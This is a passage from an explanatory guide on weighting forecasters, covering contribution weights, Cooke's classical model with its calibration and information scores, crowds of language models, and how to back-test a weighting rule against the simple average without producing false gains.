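The model lost on economic events, although it had beaten the simple average on them in the first test, by 81.73 to 77.85. The first test's weights could use events that resolved later. With only 16 economic events and about ten positive contributors on each, luck could explain much of the reversal. People's contributions on military, policy and political events were more closely related, so a record in one of these subjects probably helped identify good forecasters in the others.

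The second study avoided the problem of people choosing their own questions by using the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation and growth. Budescu and Chen merged the ranges into seven. Over 12 years of forecasts, they updated the weights once a year, using only data from past years. A forecast that gives all seven ranges the same probability scores 57.15.

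| Forecast | Simple average | Positive contributors, equal weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 57.86 | 60.31 | 60.97 |
| Economic growth | 53.39 | 54.43 | 54.48 |

The model removed about 7% of the remaining error in the inflation forecasts but only 2% in the growth forecasts, which still scored below a uniform guess. Weighting can only use knowledge that someone on the panel has. Skill at one task also only weakly predicted skill at the other. Only 27% of the economists had positive contributions on both inflation and growth, compared with at most 23% if the two had been unrelated.

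For inflation, many forecasters' contributions were consistent over time. About 31% of forecasters had positive contributions in more than 80% of quarters, and 36% did in fewer than 20%. Among the 76 economists with at least ten forecasts, 15 had positive average contributions even though they scored worse than a uniform guess on average. Budescu and Chen call them local experts because they helped only in some periods. A ranking by past accuracy would probably have excluded them.

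Budescu and Chen also tried keeping only the top contributors. Accuracy was highest with six people and equal weights, at 62.57, compared with 61.62 for the same six with contribution weights. With fewer than 16 people, equal weights always did better than contribution weights, as the example of A, B and C would suggest. With fewer than three, the results were worse than the simple average of the whole panel. They picked the best size using the same 12 years, so an organiser who fixed it in advance should expect a smaller gain.

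A forecaster's contribution also depends on who else is in the crowd. An overbold forecaster may improve the average of a large, cautious panel but worsen it if the panel is cut to six people. Olsson and Loveday address this with a sequential search, which builds a small crowd step by step and judges each change by its effect on the group. In their tests on economic forecasts, the search chose better small crowds more consistently than methods based on individual accuracy or on contribution.

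### Further tests

An American football study in the earlier version of the paper shows when contribution weights help. Budescu and Chen took 93 fans who had predicted the 2007 season's games and replaced a third of them with simulated experts. Each expert copied a real fan's predictions but was never more than 15 points off the actual result. The model identified all the experts by the third week and gave them about 90% of the weight.

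| Panel | Change in accuracy from contribution weights |
|---|---|
| 62 fans and 31 simulated experts | +15% |
| Simulated experts only | +4% |
| Fans only | −2% |

Dropping people accounted for 81% of the gain in the mixed panel. The experts were artificially good because Budescu and Chen used the game results to create them. Among the real fans alone, who were all similarly bad at this task, the weights made the forecasts slightly worse.

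The largest test with real forecasters used Good Judgment Project data covering two years and eight groups of 80 to 157 people. Scores are on the same 0 to 100 scale.

| Group | Simple average | Past-score weights | Contribution weights | Error removed by contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, individuals, untrained | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 | 51% |
| Year 1, individuals, trained | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 | 64% |
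| Year 1, teams, untrained | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 | 48% |
| Year 1, teams, trained | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 | 60% |
| Year 2, individuals, untrained | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 | 38% |
| Year 2, individuals, trained | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 | 29% |
| Year 2, teams without a coach | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 | 10% |
| Year 2, teams with a coach | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 | 11% |

Contribution weights beat the simple average in every group. *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the model performs better when forecasters have training or work in teams. Its final scores mostly support this, but its gain over the simple average was smallest in the second-year teams. Teammates share information, so their errors probably overlap more, and their simple average was already accurate. The baseline was again an average without extremizing, which is easy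 to beat in Good Judgment data.

Chen and colleagues also found that the model coped well with hypothetical forecasters who deliberately gave bad answers, because their contributions soon become negative and the model drops them. The top 20 contributors among trained individuals, chosen on 25 practice questions, scored 95.29 on 36 questions from the second year and cost 57% less than the whole group.

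Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, independently tested the method and examined how long a track record it needs before they could be confident that contribution weights would beat the simple average. They used eight or nine economists from the European Central Bank's survey, with more than 200 forecasts each. The method needed fewer than 32 past forecasts per person for inflation and at least 40 for unemployment.

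These figures are probably optimistic for yes-or-no questions, because the economists predicted quantities, for which track records become informative sooner. Huang and colleagues also left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 and chose the training forecasts at random, so some were made after the forecasts used for testing. In simulations with five forecasters, more than half of the runs showed no clear difference between the model and the simple average, often because the model weighted the forecasters equally. With long records, the model was rarely much worse than the simple average.

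### The value of errors that others do not share

*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) cites a proof that equal weights are ideal when all forecasters' errors are equally large and equally correlated. Unequal weights can therefore help only if people differ in accuracy or in how much their errors overlap. Huang and colleagues note that estimated weights fluctuate most when two forecasters are about equally accurate and highly correlated. Contribution scores summarize each person's overlap with the whole crowd in one number, so there is no need to estimate every correlation.

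How much overlap in forecasters' errors matters depends on the size of the group. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, modelled a pool with several types of forecaster, where people of the same type make similar errors. They found that the most accurate type should be in the majority in small groups, but that in large groups the type whose members' errors overlap least should dominate, even if its members are individually less accurate.

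For example, suppose economists have an error variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, while a mixed group of other professionals has an error variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.2.

| People averaged | Economists only | Other professionals only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.014 |

The economists are better in groups of up to three, and the other professionals are better in groups of four or more. In groups of 20, the other professionals' error variance is about a third lower than the economists', because nearly all of the economists' remaining error is shared.

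*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, a 2015 follow-up to *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly in large groups. The identity for the simple average is also linear, since the crowd's Brier score equals the members' mean score minus the spread of their forecasts. A group whose members score 0.01 worse on average therefore does equally well if the spread of its forecasts is 0.01 greater. A person whose forecasts are different but very inaccurate still makes the crowd worse.

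### Crowds of language models

Language models are cheap forecasters, but they learn from much of the same text, so their errors may overlap more than people's. Averaging many runs of one model helps only a little. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search reduced its Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. If the single run was typical, the spread between runs implies that averaging more of them would have reduced the score by at most about 7% in total.

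Combining different models does not always help much either. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models had a Brier score of 0.219 and the median 0.215, against 0.217 for the best single model. A prediction market scored 0.176 on the same questions. A blend with 20% weight on the models' mean and 80% on the market scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. The blended scores imply a mean squared distance of about 0.034 between the models' mean and the market. That is less than the 0.043 gap between their Brier scores, so by the rule for contributions, no positive weight on the models' mean would have improved on the market.

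Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measured each model's value much as a contribution score does. On 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament, they tried every team of five forecasts per question that could be drawn from five models, with at most three from one model. For each model, they then recorded how far the best team's score fell when that model was excluded, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

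The best team used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 worsened the team's score by about 1.7 points, removing the fine-tuned model by 0.6, and removing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no margins of error, so the size of the benefit on new questions is unknown.

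Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without letting them search the web. He trained a logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, on 160 older questions and tested it on 94 newer ones. It scored better than every individual model and better than the mean, the median and the average of the log-odds. A neural network did about equally well, which suggests that simple weights capture most of the benefit. However, logistic regression can also make the combined forecast more or less extreme, so the improvement may not come entirely from the weights.

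Past scores can be misleading for language models, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of old questions. On Douven's full set of questions, large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small ones. On questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the gap shrank to 8.9%, and the ranking of individual models was only moderately stable. An organiser who weights models by their scores on old questions may therefore reward memorised outcomes instead of forecasting skill.

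## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Skill scores and contribution scores need a history of resolved forecasts. A panel of eight volcanologists usually has none, and the events it forecasts may not resolve for decades. The organiser can still build a short record by testing the experts on questions from their own field. These are questions the experts can't already answer for certain, but whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Unlike in the earlier knowledge quizzes, the experts give a range of uncertainty as well as an answer.

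The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test against data. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists applications to nuclear safety, foodborne disease, ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

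### How the weights work

For each test question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for some quantity. One panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. An expert who answers 100, 300 and 900 is claiming a 5% chance that the number is below 100, 45% that it is between 100 and 300, 45% that it is between 300 and 900, and 5% that it is above 900. The true number was 200, which falls in the second interval.

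The calibration score tests whether the true values fall in the four intervals about as often as they should. If N is the number of questions, s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the test statistic is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

Suppose an expert's four intervals contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the ten true values. The sum in brackets is 2 × 0.2 × ln 4 + 2 × 0.3 × ln(2/3) = 0.311, so T is 20 × 0.311, or about 6.2. If the expert's percentiles were right and the questions were unrelated, T would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and would exceed 6.2 about 10% of the time. The calibration score is this probability, 0.10.

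| True values in each interval | Inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.003 |

The first row shows the best possible result with ten questions. The expert in the last row gives ranges of about the right width but underestimates every quantity, and the score penalises this too.

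An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also calculates an information score. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that an expert's four ranges take up, the score for the question is

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

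If the interval runs from 0 to 100, percentiles of 5, 50 and 95 score 0, because they spread the probability evenly. Percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The expert's information score is the average of these scores over all the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose experts A, B and C have the results in the first three rows of the table and information scores of 0.55, 1.15 and 1.15. Without a cutoff, their weights are 79%, 20% and 0.4%. Calibration affects these weights much more than information does, because A's calibration score is about 460 times C's, while A's ranges are only twice as wide as the others'.

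To choose the cutoff, the organiser tries each possible value, scores the resulting combined forecast on the test questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the value with the best product. Any cutoff between 0.10 and 0.83 would give A all the weight.

The weights apply to the experts' whole probability distributions, not to their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both ranges. In the beef example, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the averaged distributions were close to the true value of 200.

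Whether to average experts' medians or combine their full distributions can matter more than how to weight the experts. Over 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the median of an equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times the error from the median of a performance-weighted one. Equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did, and the comparison appears to have used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors.

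### Probabilities of events

The model needs a different calibration test when experts give probabilities of events. Hanea and colleagues describe a version in which experts sort events into probability bins, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, and the organiser checks how often the events in each bin happened. The information score measures how far the expert's probabilities are from 50%. A forecast of 50% scores 0, a forecast of 80% scores 0.19 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.37.

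The version for events needs many more test questions. With ten questions about quantities, all ten answers count towards the same four shares, whatever the questions are about. With events, an expert who uses ten bins needs about a hundred questions to have ten in each, and even ten are weak evidence. If six of the ten events that an expert called 80% likely happen, the expert looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time. Hanea and colleagues say that organisers often avoid test questions for this reason, and that the evidence for performance weights comes from quantities, not event probabilities.

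Calibration also may not be the right thing to reward. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Their Brier scores are 0.168 and 0.083, and lower is better, so the second forecaster wins despite being badly calibrated. Cooke presents this as a reason not to add up scores for individual questions.

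An organiser who has to forecast events could draw the opposite conclusion. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the probabilities by extremizing them, but this would not remove the first forecaster's uncertainty. The superforecasters' advantage also came from discrimination, not calibration. Weights based on Brier scores are therefore the safer choice for probabilities of events once enough questions have resolved.

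### Testing the model on new questions

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published the results of 45 panels that had used the classical model, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 test questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights, but the researchers had measured the results on the same questions they used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the results were also scored with the same formula as the weights, calibration × information, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

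Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage would hold on other questions, and whether experts have an incentive to report their honest beliefs on each one. The model is vulnerable to dishonest answers. On ten questions, an expert could give one range far below the plausible values, one far above them, and eight huge ranges, four with a median that is obviously too low and four with one that is obviously too high. One true value would then fall below its range, four between the bottom of the range and the median, four between the median and the top, and one above its range. This would earn a calibration score of 0.83 without any knowledge. Cooke defends the score on the grounds that it rewards honesty over a long series of answers, not on each answer separately.

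To test performance on other questions, Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and forecast the one removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance.

Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin example. One expert says the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After five heads and five tails, weights in proportion to how well each expert's probabilities fit the results are equal, and the combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, which raises the forecast for heads to 0.68 and leaves the removed tail with a probability of only 0.32. If a head is removed instead, it also gets a probability of 0.32.

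The argument is correct for an even split but weaker when one expert is clearly better. After eight heads and two tails, the first expert has nearly all the weight whichever toss the organiser removes.

Later tests divided each panel's questions into one set for calculating weights and another for testing them. Cooke calculated weights from each half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible division in *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014). Colson and Cooke studied 33 newer panels, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, and Cooke and colleagues later extended this test to 49 panels.

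| Test | Panels | Questions that set the weights | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | All but one | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Cooke | 13 | Each half in turn | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible subset | 45 of 62 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49, including those 33 | 80% | 42 of 49 (86%) |

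The rows overlap, so they are not five independent confirmations. Eggstaff and colleagues also split some large studies into several panels. Colson and Cooke removed these and the duplicates, then combined the remaining 40 panels with their own 33. Using every possible division, they found that performance weights did better in 54 of the 73 panels (74%). Lin and Cheng removed one question at a time, as Clemen had, and found a significant advantage in 28 panels but none when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies.

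Performance weights beat equal weights in roughly three quarters of panels, but by less than the original results suggested. In the 33 newer panels, their combined score was on average 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights and 1.4 times on new questions.

The advantage of performance weights also depends on how much the organiser values narrow ranges. In the test of 49 panels, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on new questions, against 0.54 for equal weights. They scored better overall because their distributions were much more informative. Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest, but it may be larger than that. When a panel has ten test questions, only two remain for judging the weights. On two questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has an average calibration score of about 0.56.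 The average is about 0.48 if the ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and about 0.33 if they contain it 60% of the time. A score of 0.43 therefore suggests that the ranges are too narrow, though the benchmarks would be somewhat different for panels with more questions.

The classical model also has some support from a score unrelated to its own formula. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a logarithmic score to compare the classical model with a Bayesian method of combining experts on the 45 older studies. The Bayesian method had a 0.999 probability of doing better than equal weights but only a 0.66 probability of doing better than the classical model. This suggests indirectly that the classical model also improves on equal weights by this score.

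Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts reflect skill or just luck. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times to create artificial experts, each with a random mixture of different people's answers. If the differences were only luck, shuffling would not change how the scores were distributed. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, and luck alone would produce only two or three such panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no lasting differences between experts. The test shows that skill persists from one test question to another, but it does not show that this skill carries over to the questions the panel was convened to answer.

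### Too few questions, or too similar

Many panels use about ten test questions, which is enough to identify very poor experts but not to rank the others. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert got a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. An expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time was indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one even with 50 questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

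With so few questions, one answer can change the weights a lot. In a study of how pollutants disperse in the atmosphere, when each of the 23 questions was removed in turn, one expert's weight varied from 0.41 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.59. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

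Test questions also have to resemble the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) is a good example, because it weighted experts' forecasts of food price changes by their answers about past changes. Such close matches are not always available, and skill may not transfer between subjects that seem related, as with inflation and growth among the European Central Bank's forecasters. Cross-validation cannot detect this problem, because it only tests how well some test questions predict others. Checking against the real answers usually means waiting years.

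Very similar test questions cause a different problem, because the calibration score can count one surprise as several mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined a panel on political violence in which eight of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. If attacks rose worldwide that year, all eight true values could be higher than a sensible expert expected. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions were worth only about 11 unrelated ones, and that in two other panels 18 questions were worth about 13 and 20 were worth about 11. These figures depend on assumptions about how the questions are related, and other reasonable assumptions gave 8 to 15 for the first panel.

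The correction uses the smaller number as N in the formula for T. If the ten questions in the earlier example count as only six, the expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 has a T of 3.7 instead of 6.2 and a calibration score of 0.29 instead of 0.10. The weights of A, B and C become 58%, 38% and 4%. In Calleo's simulations, the correction made the scores fairer to well-calibrated experts but did not improve the combined forecast, and sometimes made it slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for everyone, but they still gave the worst experts the least weight.

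### Weight on one or two experts

Calibration scores fall so quickly that the cutoff often leaves one or two experts with all the weight. In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the performance-weighted forecast had the same scores as the best expert alone. The method discarded the other experts' forecasts in those panels, even though the panels were convened because experts disagreed.

This is less risky than it would be in a forecasting tournament, because these experts differ far more in calibration than tournament forecasters do. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 newer panels had calibration scores below 0.05. In the test on new questions, the combined score of performance weights was 2.0 times that of equal weights in panels where they relied on one person, and 1.4 times in the other panels. However, the combined score favours narrow distributions, and averaging several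 people's distributions almost always produces a wider one than a single expert's.

Calleo's simulations evaluated forecasts with a penalty for quantile forecasts that does not have this bias. Merkle and colleagues used the same penalty in their study of adaptive tests. Eight simulated experts answered 20 test questions and then forecast 40 new quantities. In one set of panels, half the experts were well calibrated, and in the other, most were. The table gives the range of results for the uncorrected scores.

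| Weights | Effective number of experts | Change in error compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff chosen to maximise the combined score | 1.2 to 1.4 | 6% lower to 1% higher |
| No cutoff | 2.8 to 4.4 | 16% to 19% lower |

Dropping the cutoff preserved a gain that the standard procedure mostly lost. Real panels have more poorly calibrated experts than these simulations did, but calibration × information already gives such experts almost no weight, as C's 0.4% shows. Some practitioners set the cutoff low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke says this does not really fit the theory behind the scores but has worked well in practice.

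Mixing the performance weights with equal weights would also limit the harm from giving the wrong expert a large weight. Colson and Cooke suggest splitting each panel's test questions to check the weights, and they say an organiser might choose equal weights if the performance weights do worse. With ten questions, though, this check is very noisy.

A low calibration score for the best expert is a simpler warning sign. In panels whose best expert scored above 0.05, the combined score of performance weights on new questions was 1.54 times that of equal weights, compared with only 1.14 times in the other panels. In Calleo's political violence panel, all 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, but the standard procedure still gave one of them 98% of the weight.

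## Checking whether a rule beats the simple average

An organiser with enough resolved questions can back-test a rule on the panel's own record. For each question, the organiser combines the forecasts with and without the rule, using only information available before the question resolved, and then compares the scores. Small choices in the test's design can make a rule appear to help when it does not.

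### Running the test

1. Write down the rule before scoring anything. This covers the skill score, the group size k or the weighting formula, the amount of shrinkage, who replaces a member who skips a question, the baseline and the number of test questions.
2. For each question and day, calculate skill scores and weights only from questions that had resolved before that day.
3. Combine the forecasts that existed on that day in two ways, once with the rule and once with the baseline.
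4. Score both combined forecasts on every day the question was open, and average the daily scores. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes this measure, the mean daily Brier score.
5. Subtract the rule's score from the baseline's on each question, so that a positive difference is a gain.
6. Average the differences. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error of the average.

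The rule and the simple average must cover the same days. If the top ten forecasters answer a question only in its second week, the rule can use the simple average until then, or the organiser can score both methods from the second week.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) shows how to do the second step. For each of 694,442 Good Judgment Project forecasts, Martin calculated the weighted and extremized crowd forecast as it stood at that moment. The accuracy weights used only questions that had already resolved, and the updating weights counted only the updates made so far. People with no resolved questions got a weight based on updating alone. Martin took all the settings from earlier work instead of tuning them, but that work used data from the same tournament, so the settings were not entirely independent of the test. The crowd forecast beat the statistical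 models Martin trained, but the study did not compare it with the simple average.

The table applies the last two steps to five invented questions, with one day each.

| Simple average | Weighted forecast | Outcome | Score of simple average | Score of weighted forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.1600 | 0.0900 | +0.0700 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | +0.0300 |
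| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.4900 | 0.6400 | −0.1500 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | +0.0400 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | +0.0125 |

The weighted forecast beats the simple average on four of the five questions, but its average gain is only 0.0005 because it does much worse on the third. Counting wins favours rules that make forecasts bolder, so the organiser should judge a rule by its average gain.

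Comparing the methods question by question removes most of the noise. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) gives the expected Brier score of a forecast q, when the true probability is p, as p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for both methods, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and the differences between the two methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. An organiser who ignored the pairing and compared two separate averages would need about seven times as many questions for the same precision.

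If the average gain is more than about two standard errors from zero, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Diebold-Mariano test, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) sets out, is the standard version of this comparison for forecasts made at regular intervals. It adjusts the standard error for overlap between forecasts. For example, a year-ahead forecast made each quarter overlaps with those made in the three quarters before and after it, so the same unexpected event can affect the errors of both.

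The usual interval is valid only if the organiser checks the results once, after a fixed number of questions. An organiser who checks every month and stops at the first significant result will find false gains far more than 5% of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The paper applies them to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. From about the 10,000th game (roughly four seasons in), the results favoured the betting odds.

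### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the rule's true gain is 0.005, which is 5% of a Brier score of 0.10. A standard deviation of 0.08 is what chance produces when the two combined forecasts differ by 0.10 on events with a true probability of 20% or 80%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the gain is real. The formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing AI models, is

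number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (gain)².

Here that is 7.85 × 0.0064/0.000025, or about 2,000 independent questions. The Good Judgment Project closed 498 questions in four years.

The standard deviation must come from the differences themselves. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a common shortcut, which adjusts a formula for two separate groups, gives only about half the sample size needed.

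| Independent questions | Smallest gain the test can detect with 80% power | Chance of a significant gain if the true gain is 0.005 | Chance that the rule looks worse than the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.032 | 6% | 33% |
| 200 | 0.016 | 14% | 19% |
| 500 | 0.010 | 29% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 80% | 0.3% |

A panel with 50 questions can detect a very large improvement, such as extremizing that cuts the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.04, or serious damage from a rule. But it can't distinguish a gain of 0.005 from no gain or a small loss. If a rule appears to gain 0.008, the 95% interval runs from about −0.014 to +0.030. If the true gain is 0.005, a significant result would overstate it, because the observed gain would have to be at least 0.022, more than four times as large.

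Milder rules are easier to test. Suppose the rule's forecast and the simple average typically differ by 0.10. By the earlier identity for averages, a forecast halfway between them scores better than the mean of their two scores by 0.10²/4, or 0.0025. The full rule gains 0.005 over the simple average, so the halfway forecast gains half of that plus 0.0025, which is also 0.005. Its score differences from the simple average vary only about half as much, so about 500 questions would be enough instead of 2,000.

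Related questions reduce the effective number. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of questions is worth

number of questions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Fifty questions in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, provide about as much information as 23 independent questions. The smallest detectable gain therefore rises from 0.032 to 0.047, and detecting a gain of 0.005 takes about 4,400 questions grouped this way instead of 2,000 independent ones.

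These corrections can be much larger. Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error of a model's score was about three times the naive one. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with AI coding tools, 13 repeated runs on each task gave only as much information as one to five independent runs. Daily scores on the same question are the extreme case, because 90 days of forecasts still have only one outcome.

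Some links between questions are harder to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of forecasting US policy for 2025 before the 2024 presidential election. Forecasters who assumed the right winner would do well on dozens of questions, and a rule that gave them more weight could look excellent because of one lucky guess. The paper recommends several separate test periods with different starting dates, so that an event like this can affect only one of them.

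### False gains

The most obvious mistake is to score a rule on the same questions that set its weights, which was Clemen's objection to the early tests of Cooke's method. Leaving out one question at a time avoids this but can still let later outcomes influence the weights. Suppose a panel makes its forecasts in February, a ceasefire collapses in March, and eight questions about the war resolve as only the pessimists expected. When the test leaves out one of these questions, the pessimists get more weight on it because they scored well on the other seven, but an organiser combining the forecasts in February could not have known those scores.

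To detect this leak, the organiser can recalculate the weights from earlier questions only and check whether the gain shrinks. Budescu and Chen ran both kinds of test, and most of their gain remained. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a study of neural networks, leakage changed the measured error by more than 20% in some cases. It most affected ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after training it on the other nine. The size of the effect may differ for panels of people. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends testing in time order when there is enough data. The earliest questions can then only build track records, so if a panel uses the first 20 of its 50 questions for this, only 30 remain for the test.

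Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can have resolved by now only if the event happened or became impossible. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way. If most of them resolved yes, panel members who overestimate the chance of change will have better track records than they should. To avoid this, the organiser can wait until a question's deadline has passed before using it in skill scores or in the test.

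Choosing k after seeing the results produces apparent gains from noise. Suppose an organiser tries ten group sizes on 50 questions, none of them has any real advantage, and the standard error of each gain is 0.011. If the ten results were independent, the best would show a gain of about 0.017 on average, more than three times the gain of 0.005 in the example. Neighbouring group sizes share most of their members, so the bias is smaller than this, but it grows if the organiser also tries several skill scores and weighting formulas.

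*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) uses simulated prices that moved at random to show how picking the best-scoring version of a rule can overstate its skill. The best version of a trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 1.62 over the first 400 days, although no version had a positive expected profit. Cross-validation does not prevent this if the organiser picks the rule with the best cross-validation score and then reports that same score. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that this practice has inflated the reported skill of weather models.

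There are two ways to check whether the best version of a rule won by chance. One is to set aside a final group of questions and use it only once, after choosing a version. The other, described in *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019), is to divide the data into halves in many ways, pick the best version on one half and see how often it falls below the median version on the other. If this happens about half the time, choosing the best version was no better than choosing at random. When several versions each get a significance test, the threshold should be stricter. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison, not just those reported. Under one of its methods, Holm's procedure, the smallest of 20 p-values would need to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

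A weak baseline makes a rule look better than it is. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, for example, the median of all the forecasts was harder to beat than their mean. The organiser should compare the rule with the mean, the median and an extremized average whose extremizing factor was estimated from earlier questions.

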